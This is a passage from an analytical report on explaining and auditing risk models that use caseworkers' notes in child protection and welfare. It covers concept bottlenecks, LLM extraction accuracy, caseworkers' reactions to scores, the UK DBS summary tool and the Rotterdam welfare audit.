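| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.243 | 0.230 | 0.236 | 0.136 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.270 | 0.155 |

CAST had a higher AUC-PR than ordinary training in three of the four rows, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The gains in ordinary AUC were significant in the same three rows. The researchers trained each version with one random seed, so the significance tests don't account for differences between training runs. Deleting artifacts from the text worked about as well as CAST in one row and clearly worse in another. An agency could reasonably try deleting artifacts first, since it is much simpler.

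The weighted sum is the only version in the table that people could read in the way Rudin recommends, and it was the least accurate in every row. The comparison is a little unfair to it, because the researchers didn't adapt the underlying network to the task. CAST keeps several neural network layers between the features and the prediction. It removes some things from the network's input, but the explanation of each prediction is still an attribution calculated afterwards.

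Mu and Chen therefore checked the attributions against exact ablation. In 30 documents, they removed about 180 features one at a time and measured the change in the score. The attributions ranked the features in almost the same order as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.976. Their sizes were much less accurate, with an average relative error of 0.38, so a list of the top features is more trustworthy than their attribution values.

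The check also shares a weakness with the method. In the earlier example, either "relapse" or "heroin" was enough to raise a child's probability. If each word had its own feature and both features were active, each feature's attribution would be zero, and so would the effect of removing that feature alone. The two measurements would agree, but neither would show that the features mattered together.

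No clinician checked the labels. The three runs usually agreed, but a model can make the same mistake three times. One feature that raised the predicted risk is labelled "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of lung disease, in the main results, but its sample passage mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which looks like standard advice on when to call a doctor. Another feature, supposedly about whether the patient had major surgery, responded to the printed heading for that section. In the paper's longer list, the feature that raised the predicted risk most was a soft abdomen, which is a normal finding.

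The labeling model was also lenient, and classified between 71% and 80% of features as related to mortality. A list of plausible medical terms might make a doctor trust the prediction more, even though nobody has verified the labels. Mu and Chen acknowledge that clinicians should review the labels, and that features labeled as artifacts may carry valid clinical information or be related to patients' demographics.

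Some of the network's activity has no label. The features only approximate h, and CAST passes the difference on unchanged to avoid losing useful medical information. That difference could also contain information about race, writing style or an artifact that the autoencoder failed to separate. An auditor could test this by training a classifier on the difference alone. If the classifier predicted death or race well, the list of features would be leaving out something important.

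Even with perfect labels, a readable list might be too long. Shen used a weighted sum of features, each marked only as present or absent in a clinical trial plan. LASSO removed the unneeded features and left between 40 and 222, depending on the task. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, so a caseworker couldn't keep 222 contributions in mind while deciding about a family.

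### Turning notes into fields

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts that people have named, and then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. In child protection, the concepts might be "drug use in the home" and "a relative can help with care". This addresses several problems with word counts, because "paramour" and "boyfriend" can lead to the same concept prediction, and "no sign of heroin" can lead to a prediction of no drug use in the home.

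The concept values can still hide information. Suppose a network gives "drug use in the home" a value of 0.95 when the notes mention heroin and 0.80 when they mention cannabis. The final step can use that difference, even though a reader sees only that both families probably have drugs in the home. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) warns that training often adds this kind of information because it improves accuracy. (The literature calls this leakage too, but it is a different problem from notes that record a decision.)

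Strict yes-or-no answers help limit hidden information, although *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that some can remain. Some designs also let the final step use information that never passes through the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) therefore warns that accurate concepts don't guarantee that the final prediction depends only on those concepts. The remainder in CAST similarly lets information bypass the concepts.

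One way to limit the problem is to have a separate language model answer fixed questions about each note, and to use only the answers as inputs to a simple formula. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called HACHI that does this. A language model suggests yes-or-no questions and answers them for every patient, and a LASSO logistic regression predicts the outcome from the answers. Clinicians and data scientists review the result, change the instructions and run the system again.

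They first used it to predict brain injury in children who came to an emergency department after a blow to the head. The first version had an AUC of 0.92, but its five questions quickly showed that this was misleadingly high. One was about bleeding in the brain, which doctors usually discover from a scan, and many of the children had come from other hospitals with a diagnosis already in their notes. Another was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, which reflected what staff had written down more than the child's condition.

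The team removed the patients who already had scan results and allowed only questions about the patient. After two more rounds the model had these weights:

| Question | Weight | A "yes" multiplies the odds of a brain injury by |
|---|---|---|
| Did the child lose consciousness? | +1.58 | 4.9 |
| Is the child's mental state altered? | +0.73 | 2.1 |
| Does the child have a headache? | +0.25 | 1.3 |
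| Did the child injure their head? | +0.08 | 1.1 |
| Is the child walking normally? | −0.22 | 0.8 |

The final AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for a widely used clinical rule applied to the same notes. The readable format also helped the team find the flaws in the first version, which supports Rudin's argument that a model is easier to improve when people understand it. The third version had an AUC of 0.93 at one hospital campus and 0.71 at the other, a gap the team found only by testing the campuses separately. Giving the two campuses equal weight raised the lower AUC to 0.80.

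When a normal coma score appeared to raise the risk, the team made a more debatable change, requiring each weight to have the sign that the language model predicted. This makes the formula easier to accept, but it may remove a useful warning, because a surprising sign can reveal a fault in the data. A surprising sign can also be correct for a particular combination of inputs.

In a second test, HACHI predicted kidney injury after surgery. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.70 when the team added questions about the operation, and to 0.73 when they defined the questions more precisely and added medications. On patients from a later period, the last two versions performed about equally well (0.77 and 0.76), compared with 0.67 for an established score. Feng and colleagues compared HACHI with existing scores and lists of risk factors, not with a neural network using the whole notes, so their results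 don't show how much accuracy is lost by using only ten questions.

K and colleagues turned the same admission notes into answers to 50 questions, such as the patient's age, medications and mental state on arrival. For an ordinary Qwen3-8B model, this lowered the AUC-PR from 0.532 to 0.467. Scoring each answer separately and adding up the scores lowered it only a little further, to 0.451. All seven language models did worse with the answers than with the original notes. In this test, most of the loss came from reducing the notes to answers, and little from making the final formula readable.

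People can correct fields, and this practical advantage may justify some loss. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds concepts from clinical notes to a model that diagnoses a severe lung condition, and studies what happens when someone corrects a wrong concept. A caseworker could likewise correct a mistaken "drug use in the home: yes" and immediately see the new score. With HACHI, staff could answer the questions themselves, so the hospital would no longer need a language model to calculate scores.

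### How accurate are the fields?

Language models are now good at extracting many simple facts. Klusty, Solie and colleagues ran models on a hospital's own secure computers and found them highly accurate when checked against expert annotations (*Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records*, 2025). The system also found several mistakes that the reviewers had missed.

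*Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) describes earlier tests on child welfare records, in which small models agreed almost perfectly with the reference labels on whether a record involved substance problems, opioids or firearms. Agreement on domestic violence was lower but still substantial. A plausible explanation is that a record usually names a drug or a gun, while identifying domestic violence may depend on who did what to whom and whether the reader believes the account.

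Judging a family's progress is harder still. In the Canadian study, Moon and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether each of 6,031 case notes showed progress on an activity in the family's service plan. They compared its answers with labels by a researcher, who consulted two colleagues from the agency about unclear notes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

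| Length of case | Agreement | Kappa | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 145 days | 80% | 0.60 | 27% | 14% |
| 146 to 232 days | 78% | 0.55 | 32% | 14% |
| 233 to 387 days | 73% | 0.40 | 47% | 15% |
| 388 to 840 days | 73% | 0.47 | 38% | 13% |

Some errors came from words with a special meaning in child welfare. If the plan called for a "safety plan", the model tended to count any note about safety. It also missed progress when it didn't recognize a hospital's acronym. Because the researchers had removed names, it often couldn't tell whether the right parent had done the activity. The model they used dates from 2024 and has only 8 billion parameters. A stronger model with access to the names and a list of local terms would probably avoid many of these mistakes.

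A better model wouldn't settle what counts as progress. Under one plan, the agency would help two separated parents work with a family mediator. The parents kept fighting, and the caseworker reluctantly arranged the children's visits between them. The colleagues from the agency said that managers might not count this as progress on the plan, because mediation isn't part of a caseworker's job, but that it could also count, because caseworkers often do such things to build trust with a family. Managers and frontline workers could disagree about this, and so could two frontline workers.

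A field labeled "progress: yes" doesn't show this disagreement. The agency would have to write down a definition of progress before anyone could say whether the model's answer was right, and the choice of definition would affect families' scores.

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, show how such labels can become a risk score. For a study of how agencies allocate scarce help, they used the same kind of model to label 37,201 notes about 583 families:

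risk = 1 − (notes showing progress / all notes)

A family with 22 progress notes out of 40 gets a score of 0.45. This is the easiest formula in this section to read, but errors in the labels can make it misleading. Suppose half of the notes in each of two cases really show progress, so both families should score 0.50. At the error rates in the table, a case from the shortest group would score about 0.44, and one from the group lasting 233 to 387 days would score about 0.34. The second family would look safer only because the model makes more false positive errors on longer cases.

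The formula can also raise a family's risk score because of the agency's own delays. Moon and colleagues found that in the longest cases, new problems often made the existing plan outdated, for example when a parent was under house arrest and couldn't make the planned visits. Caseworkers then wrote about the new problems, and fewer notes matched the old goals. Even with perfect labels, the family's risk score would rise until someone updated the plan.

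## What caseworkers do with scores and explanations

A risk score affects a family only if caseworkers act on it. Wildeman and three co-authors studied this in Douglas County, Colorado, using transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers decided which of 207 new referrals to investigate. The county randomly chose which teams could see a risk score.

The score came from a LASSO model with 460 structured features. Like Allegheny's, it ran from 1 to 20, predicted removal within two years and didn't draw on notes or the new allegation. Teams spent about 12 minutes on an average referral. They read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and formed a view before looking at the score.

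### How teams reacted to the number

When the score matched the team's view, the caseworkers welcomed it and moved on. The researchers never saw anyone question such a score.

Scores in the middle frustrated caseworkers, who had to make a yes-or-no decision. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed how many children with each score were expected to enter care, which could have made a 12 more informative, but the teams discussed only the score.

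Caseworkers paid most attention to scores that differed from their own judgments, but mostly to explain why the model was wrong. They thought it relied too heavily on old records, gave too much weight to certain factors or lacked context. One team decided not to investigate a referral with a score of 19 because the problems on record were "from the past" and the agency had already looked into them. In another case, the parents had been sober for two weeks, and the team guessed that alcohol had made the score too high.

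The software gave no reasons for its scores, so the teams had to guess. They were right that the model had no information about the new allegation. But some expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, and this model didn't use criminal records. A list of the model's inputs would have corrected that mistake.

A high score changed only two decisions. In one, a team had decided against investigating an allegation of physical abuse because crucial information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, one caseworker urged the others to take the uncertainty more seriously. In the other, a team had dropped an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, the team contacted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a joint investigation.

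The researchers also found no association between the scores and the teams' decisions, but this estimate is imprecise. With a ten-point higher score, the odds of an investigation could be anywhere from about 60% lower to about 80% higher. The transcripts are better evidence, although they come from a single county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

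### When scores did make a difference

Studies in other places suggest that caseworkers don't always ignore scores. Allegheny County strongly encouraged its hotline staff to investigate the highest-scoring referrals, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). A technical fault had miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so staff sometimes saw wrong scores, though the errors were often small. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, cite research from this period as evidence that experts can partly correct an algorithm's biases by using information it lacks. Allegheny's staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, so they could have noticed a problem without an explanation of the model.

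Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, studied 121 counties in eight states and estimated that using risk models during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment cases by about 1% on average. The reduction was concentrated among Black and Hispanic children and among children at relatively low risk.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized evaluation in Northampton County that covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months. When supervisors could see the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, while little changed for other children. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities had widened.

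The results in Northampton may differ from those in Douglas County because the decisions were different. Supervisors in Northampton were choosing which cases needed closer attention, and a ranking suits that task. Screening teams have to decide whether a particular allegation justifies an investigation, and a high score based on old records may not help much with that. If a score predicts foster care, though, placing more high-scoring children also makes the score look more accurate, whether or not those children needed to leave home.

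Grimon and Mills ran a randomized trial in another Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children and about 170 caseworkers, who met in teams of about five. For about half of the families, the team could look up a score after reading the allegation. The model again used only structured data. The caseworkers knew what kinds of information it used, but not why a particular child's score was high or low.

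Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this result was only marginally significant (p = 0.068). An index that combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers chose the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not this way of combining them, so the evidence for a benefit is encouraging rather than conclusive.

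Teams with the score investigated about as many families as before, and no more of the high-scoring ones, so they didn't achieve this result by following the score. Many high-scoring children already had open cases, and 30% of those with the highest score had been investigated within the past year, so another visit might have added little. But among the children teams did investigate, access to the score raised the share found to have injuries by about five percentage points, from about 6%.

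This result also weakens the statistical evidence from Douglas County. Scores can help a team even when they are unrelated to its decisions, if seeing them changes how the team thinks about the rest of the file.

The teams' notes give some support for that explanation. When the score was available, notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to include words about time, such as "new" or "prior". Children's outcomes improved mainly in referrals where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. The researchers suggest that the score summarized a long history and left the team more time to discuss what had changed, but they can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded people to consider the family's history.

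### Does adding an explanation help?

The Colorado trial compared having a score with having none, so it didn't measure what an explanation would add. Its results show that a score may help without an explanation.

Caseworkers want explanations. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county. They first asked three teams to review past referrals using a score that came without reasons. One team said, "Wish we knew how we got to the score." The researchers then built several displays to explain the scores and tested them with 13 of the screeners and 12 data or social scientists with no screening experience.

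Each participant was shown up to seven real allegations with the names changed. The structured data behind the scores was simulated to protect families' privacy. The main display listed each feature's contribution to the score, calculated with a Shapley-value method, with "risk factors" in red and "protective factors" in blue. After each case, participants chose the displays that had helped:

| Display | Screeners | Non-experts |
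|---|---|---|
| Contributions to this child's score | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Tool for changing a feature and seeing the new score | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Typical feature values among children with this score | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Overall importance of each feature | 0% | 0% |

Screeners clearly preferred explanations of individual cases to explanations of the whole model. They complained that the list of features was too long, since the model had more than 400, many with almost no effect. The model also included a child's age both as a number and as a set of age groups, and one could contribute a lot while the other contributed nothing. The researchers combined these overlapping features and showed only ten features by default.

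Screeners also worried that people using the tool for changing features would misread its results as advice about what to do for the family. They thought the tool would be more useful for reviewing decisions afterwards.

The explanations didn't stop people from deferring to the model. Non-experts said they had relied on it "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46% of cases, compared with 16% for the screeners. One non-expert didn't understand an allegation and decided to "completely defer to the model here". The screeners' experience probably did more than the display to keep them from deferring to the model.

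Zytek and colleagues show that screeners find contributions helpful, but they do not show that contributions improve screeners' decisions. Every participant saw the explanations, so there was no comparison group. The children in the data were also simulated, so nobody could check whether their scores were right.

Screeners' trust is a poor proxy for the model's accuracy. The most common reason their trust increased was that the model agreed with them. The Douglas County teams likewise never questioned a score that matched their own view. If a team and the model are both wrong in the same direction, an explanation may get very little scrutiny.

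A proper test would randomly give some caseworkers a score and others a score with an explanation, and would include some scores that the researchers knew to be wrong. Suppose that each group reviews 100 past cases, and that the score points to the right decision in 80 of them. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right scores followed | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
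| Wrong scores rejected | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 74% |

The explanation makes decisions more accurate overall because it leads caseworkers to accept more of the correct scores. But it also leads them to accept 18 of the 20 wrong ones. An agency that measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanation helped, even though its caseworkers had become much worse at catching the model's mistakes. This matters most if the model later develops a fault, as Allegheny's did, because the share of wrong scores would increase.

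For a hybrid model, the test should also compare real highlights with highlights on random words. If caseworkers trust the score just as much with random highlights, they are responding to the appearance of an explanation rather than its content. The result could also differ between notes and structured features, because checking a highlighted word takes longer than checking a count of referrals.

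### Meeting your own words again

Notes raise another problem, because the person reading an explanation may have written the text it highlights. Suppose a caseworker visits a family in March and writes that the mother "seemed evasive". In October someone makes a new referral. The hybrid model gives the child a high score and highlights "evasive". The caseworker, who already distrusted the mother, takes the score as independent confirmation.

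Counting one impression twice can make a large difference to the caseworker's estimate. Suppose the caseworker would otherwise put the chance of danger at 20%, and thinks that evasiveness doubles the odds. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2, which is a probability of 33%. If the caseworker then treats the highlight as a second sign of evasiveness and doubles the odds again, the probability rises to 50%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the mother.

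The model's response to "evasive" is based on what happened to many other families, which could be useful to a caseworker who has seen only a few such cases. But it doesn't show whether this mother was evasive. The earlier outcomes may also not be independent of caseworkers' judgments, since some of those children may have entered care partly because a caseworker distrusted their parents.

This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, and the studies discussed here could not test it because the scores in Douglas County, in Grimon and Mills's trial and in *Sibyl* all came from structured data. In the Douglas County transcripts, caseworkers treated a matching score as support for their decision, and one said that if the score supports you, "you're good". These transcripts make the argument plausible.

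A screener can mistake a colleague's highlighted opinion for new evidence in the same way.

An agency could reduce the risk by showing the author, the date and the full sentence next to each highlight. It could also run the neutral-notes test on the current caseworker's notes alone, so that the caseworker can see how much of the score depended on what they wrote.

Scores can also end up in the notes. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams wrote the score in their discussion notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. If the county later trained a hybrid model on those notes, old scores could influence new ones. An explanation might then highlight "score 18" as evidence of risk. Developers could remove most of these numbers automatically, but a sentence such as "the tool was also worried" would be harder to catch.

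### A citation can't show what is missing

A tool can also point caseworkers to passages without giving a score. Caseworkers at the UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) decide whom to ban from working with children or vulnerable adults. Employers and other organizations refer people to the DBS and send evidence. In its guidance, the DBS asks for documents such as witness statements, minutes of disciplinary hearings and social services records.

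In October 2026 the DBS published a transparency record for a tool that summarizes this evidence. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length. The tool produces a PDF of key points, each with a citation to its source document. The PDF appears when a caseworker first opens a referral that arrived through the online portal. One AI model writes the text, another describes images, and a third helps search the documents. The tool makes no decisions, and caseworkers still have to review the evidence.

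Citations let a caseworker who doubts a sentence in the summary open the source and read the original wording, which is much better than seeing a highlighted word on its own. The tool also automatically checks whether its statements follow from the passages it retrieved.

Those checks can't find a passage that the search missed. Suppose a referral about a teaching assistant contains a 60-page file. The summary describes one incident and cites the right pages, but the search missed page 41, where a witness describes a second incident. A caseworker who follows every citation will find no mistake. Illingworth is especially worried that a case like this could end at the first review because nothing in the summary seems serious. An omission could also hurt the person under review, for example if a witness withdrew the accusation on page 41.

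The DBS would need two figures to measure both kinds of error. For example, an experienced caseworker might read a file without the summary and list 20 important facts. If the summary contains 16 of them and all its statements are accurate, its citations are 100% correct, but it covers only 80% of the important facts. Checking more citations would not reveal the four missing facts.

The DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and then on about 140 real cases. According to Illingworth, the DBS hasn't published a figure for how often the summaries are right. The transparency record lists omissions and excessive reliance on the summaries as risks. The remedies it lists include training, quality checks on a sample of cases and a requirement to review the source documents.

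That last requirement would catch an omission if caseworkers read the whole file, but not if they only open the pages the summary cites. About 16 caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 referrals a month, or three or four each per working day. If the summaries are usually good, reading every page will often seem like a waste of time, and caseworkers who stop doing it won't be able to tell from the citations that something is missing.

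## What auditors and affected families can check and contest

Caseworkers can open the file behind a score, but outside auditors and families usually have to ask for access. The most detailed outside audit of a model like this examined one that Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud. The auditors tested the model by changing one input at a time, which works well for fixed fields but much less well for notes.

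### Auditing Rotterdam's welfare model

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021 the city gave them risk scores between 0 and 1 and investigated those with the highest scores, about 1,000 people a year. The city built the model with the consulting company Accenture. The version that journalists later obtained had 315 inputs and 500 boosted decision trees. It predicted any breach of the rules, including honest mistakes.

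Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years getting the material for its audit. Its journalists filed more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries, according to the newsroom's *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Rotterdam gave them more than any other city did. It first sent the source code, the list of variables and its own evaluations, and later, facing possible court action, the trained model.

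Rotterdam refused to release the training data over privacy concerns and sent charts of each variable instead. But the code behind the charts contained the real records, without names or phone numbers. The city confirmed that it had released them by mistake. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) points out that most municipalities disclose less, whether deliberately or by accident.

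With the model and the data, the journalists could run two kinds of test. The simpler one compared real groups, such as the men and women in the data. The other made two copies of the whole dataset, set everyone in one copy to "woman" and everyone in the other to "man", and scored both. Everything else about each person stayed the same. They then compared how many people in each copy scored above the threshold for the riskiest 10%:

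ratio = share flagged when everyone is a woman / share flagged when everyone is a man

The shares were about 11.3% and 9.0%, so the ratio was 1.25. The journalists ran this test for every variable and for some combinations:

| Copies compared | How much likelier the first copy was to be flagged |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.25 times |
| Poor Dutch and good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Mothers with money problems and men with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 times |
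| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 times |

The two tests can produce very different results. Real parents were about 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. But when the journalists changed the data so that everyone had one child, only about 9% more people than expected crossed the threshold. Most of the difference therefore came from other things that parents have in common, such as a past relationship.

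Rotterdam didn't release the results of the investigations, so the audit couldn't establish whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others. It couldn't have found a gap in false positives like the one in Field and colleagues' study. The training data also included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, even though age was the model's most important variable.

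At least one earlier version of the model seems to have done better than "essentially random guessing", which is how one expert described the model's performance after reviewing it for the journalists. In a 2017 pilot, the city investigated 151 people with high scores and 101 chosen at random, without telling the investigators which were which. It ended the benefits of 22.5% of the first group and 9% of the second, according to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), a draft project report. When repayments and other findings were included, the difference was smaller (40% and 31%) and not statistically significant.

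The public description of the model would have misled an auditor who had nothing else to check. The Algorithm Register's entry, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, says that the model didn't process information such as age or health status. But *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reproduces part of the city's ranking of the variables, and age is at the top. The ranking also includes psychological and physical problems. The city marked those for removal in 2021, which might explain the statement about health, but it kept age.

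Van Schie and colleagues argue that officials could have spotted the problem before using the model, by comparing its list of variables with the history of Dutch welfare policy. This requires much less access than rescoring the data, and it works for inputs with names like "age at first childbirth". It would work less well for a list of 1,000 words, because ordinary words can reveal race too.

### What the model did with caseworkers' comments

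Rotterdam had tried a hybrid model. In 2016 its developers counted about 1,400 common word stems in caseworkers' reports of conversations and added the counts to roughly 400 structured features:

| Model | Accuracy | Share of the top 500 with a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Structured features | 68% | 90% |
| Structured features and word counts | 68% | 89% |

About half of the people in this data had broken a rule. The model used the words, but they did not significantly improve its accuracy. The developers recommended getting more out of the structured data before investing in text.

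Caseworkers' comments still entered the model in another form. Gemeente Rotterdam describes how the developers turned records into features, for example by checking whether anything had been written about a person's motivation. The model the journalists audited also had true-or-false inputs for whether the file contained a remark on subjects such as the person's disposition, and other inputs that counted the words caseworkers had written.

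For these fields, the city encoded only whether a comment was present, so "Very motivated, applies for ten jobs a week" and "refuses all work" would be the same input. The developers built in this note-presence effect deliberately, though perhaps without thinking of it that way.

Either a comment or the lack of one could raise a person's risk score. Lighthouse Reports found that a comment about low self-esteem could increase the score. In the profile of a migrant worker, the absence of comments in fields such as "attitude" slightly raised it. People with poor Dutch were less likely to have such comments, so an empty field could partly act as a proxy for poor Dutch.

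In the pilot version, the most important feature was *persoonlijke_eigenschappen_vulling* (roughly "personal characteristics, filled in"). Its name suggests that it measured how much of that part of the file staff had completed. It averaged 31.4 among the high-scoring people in the pilot and 26.6 among those chosen at random. Nearly all of the top nine features reflected the city's dealings with people rather than the people themselves.

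Getting an unfair remark about motivation corrected therefore wouldn't change this input unless the city deleted the comment altogether.

### Changing one fact in a note

Even with fixed fields, it is hard to change one variable at a time because some variables depend on others. If someone has no children, setting "parent" to true creates a parent with zero children. The journalists found more than 130 rules linking variables in Rotterdam's code and data, and they changed linked variables together. Some of their invented people may still have been unusual, such as a person over 60 with a small child.

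But an auditor can write those rules down. Notes don't come with a list of which sentences depend on which. Suppose an auditor wants to know how much the alleged violence raised the score in Maya's case. The original note reads:

> MGM called. She said paramour hit M in front of Maya. M denied this. M said paramour moved out.

If the auditor changes "hit" to "did not hit", the mother is denying something that nobody alleged, and the grandmother no longer has an obvious reason to call. If the auditor deletes the denial as well, two things have changed. The boyfriend's departure might also need to go, if he left because of the violence. Each of these rewrites is a reasonable version of "the same note without the violence", and each could get a different score (these numbers are invented):

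| Version of the note | Maya's score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 |
| "hit" becomes "did not hit" | 0.58 |
| "hit" becomes "argued with" | 0.47 |
| Accusation and denial deleted | 0.41 |
| Accusation, denial and departure deleted | 0.44 |

The allegation added between 0.02 and 0.19, depending on the rewrite. If it had been recorded in a column instead of a note, the auditor would have a single number. The first rewrite has little effect because the word "hit" is still in the note, so it mostly tests whether the model handles negation.

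Rewriting notes works best when the fact being changed appears in predictable places. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics used real care notes about 617 older people in London. He copied the notes, changing only the person's gender, and had language models summarize both versions. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men, so its summaries could make women's needs look smaller. Summaries from Meta's Llama 3 did not show this pattern.

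These models wrote summaries rather than risk scores, and they are now old. But the same pairs of notes would work for a risk model, and the study shows that an auditor can run Rotterdam's test on real social care records. Gender is unusually easy to swap because notes reveal it mostly through names, titles and pronouns. Poverty and a parent's race have no similar set of words to change.

An auditor can also change a note's wording while keeping the facts the same. If replacing "whooped" with "spanked" lowers the score, the score depends on how people talk. This test doesn't require the auditor to judge which facts belong together.

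### What an audit of a hybrid model needs

The accidental disclosure that completed the Rotterdam audit would have been much more serious if it had included free-text notes. Rotterdam's developers could replace citizens' identification numbers with codes, cut birth dates to the year and drop the letters from postcodes. But their privacy assessment concluded that they couldn't fully anonymize the conversation reports, which might contain email addresses, enough detail to identify someone, or information that staff should never have recorded.

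Even if an auditor replaced the names in the notes, a neighbor could recognize a family from an account of a fire, a custody fight and a child with a rare illness. Removing those details too would leave little to test.

Field and colleagues got access to the child protection notes they studied through an agreement with the county and with approval from an ethics board. They kept the notes on an encrypted remote server that only approved researchers could use. This is probably the most realistic arrangement for a full audit, but it lets the agency choose who gets access, and few counties would likely choose a newsroom that suspects them of discrimination. A regulator or a court could order the agency to give access to an auditor it would otherwise refuse.

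Auditors can also test a model on synthetic data. Lighthouse Reports generated artificial records that resembled the training data, to check that its results didn't depend on testing the model with the same data it had learned from. Because these records are anonymous, other people can use them to repeat the tests. Versluis (2025), in *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, used the journalists' framework to re-examine the model's fairness, but without real fraud labels she couldn't determine how accurate it was for each group. Synthetic notes would be a worse substitute for real data than synthetic records are. A language model can write a convincing case note, but it may not reproduce one office's abbreviations or its habit of writing "no marks" after every visit, and a risk model may rely on those details.

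The auditor also needs the notes as they stood when the model produced the score. Rotterdam's first models used data that the city had extracted after the investigations. In that data, people with addresses in Suriname or Breda were much more likely to have broken the rules, but only because investigators had discovered where they lived and updated their addresses. One of the models learned this pattern. The developers then wrote a script, called Tardis, to reconstruct what the city had known just before each investigation. A similar script for notes would need every earlier version of each note, including text that a caseworker later edited or deleted.

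With that access, an auditor could run several checks, and each would miss something:

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read the selection and cleaning rules, and count the dropped notes | A name filter that drops more notes about one group of families | What the model does with the notes that remain |
| Read the word list | Words that shouldn't affect a score, such as a provider's name | Information spread over many ordinary words |
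| Replace notes with neutral ones, group by group | Notes that raise scores more for one group | Which facts or words are responsible |
| Rewrite one fact or one phrase | The effect of a particular allegation or way of speaking | Anything the auditor didn't think of changing |
| Compare scores with outcomes | More false positives in one group | Outcomes that were themselves unfair |

The third check is most like Rotterdam's copied datasets, because the auditor can apply it to everyone. Suppose that, among families with notes, the model flags 42% of Black families and 36% of White families. With neutral notes, it flags 37% and 35%. The caseworkers' notes therefore add five percentage points for Black families and one for White families. The auditor still wouldn't know whether the notes about Black families described more danger or the same events in different words, but could use rewritten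 notes to investigate.

### What a family can see and correct

Many people investigated in Rotterdam didn't know whether the model had picked them or the city had chosen them another way, either at random or by theme, such as men living alone. A *WIRED* article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that outside auditors had criticized this. Another copy of the article, in the AI Incident Database, describes recipients who struggled to find out, including a 35-year-old man whom the city had told in 2018 that he was under investigation. Some people formally requested their data, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*.

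The city's privacy assessment says people could see their data, correct it and ask for its deletion through the normal process. But the same project report tells staff that the scores are hard to interpret and shouldn't be used for communication. A person could therefore correct a record without learning whether it had affected the score.

Families can check and contest structured records more easily than notes. A mother usually knows how many children she has and whether she has been to jail, and she can use a document to disprove a wrong entry in the database. She probably doesn't know that a caseworker called her "evasive" after a visit, and no document could disprove that description.

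Agencies have good reasons to withhold some notes. Maya's note includes what her grandmother told the agency in confidence, and another note might identify the neighbor who called the hotline. An agency could black out those parts, but they may be what raised the score. The mother would then know that an accusation existed and have no way to answer it.

When someone disputes an opinion, an agency may leave the note unchanged and add the person's own statement to the file. This is a sensible compromise when people read the file, but it can backfire with a model that counts words. In the earlier example, Leo's notes mentioned heroin once and his probability of entering care was 40%. Suppose his mother adds the sentence "Nobody in my home uses heroin", and "heroin" is the only word in it that is in the model's vocabulary. The count for "heroin" doubles and its rescaled value rises from 0.40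 to 0.66, so her denial raises Leo's probability to 49%.

Correcting a note is only useful if the agency also changes the model's input and runs the model again. The agency has to find every note that repeats the disputed claim, including summaries that other caseworkers copied from the original note. It should then tell the family the old and new scores and reconsider any decision that relied on the old one.

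### Would a word list or an ablation satisfy the law?

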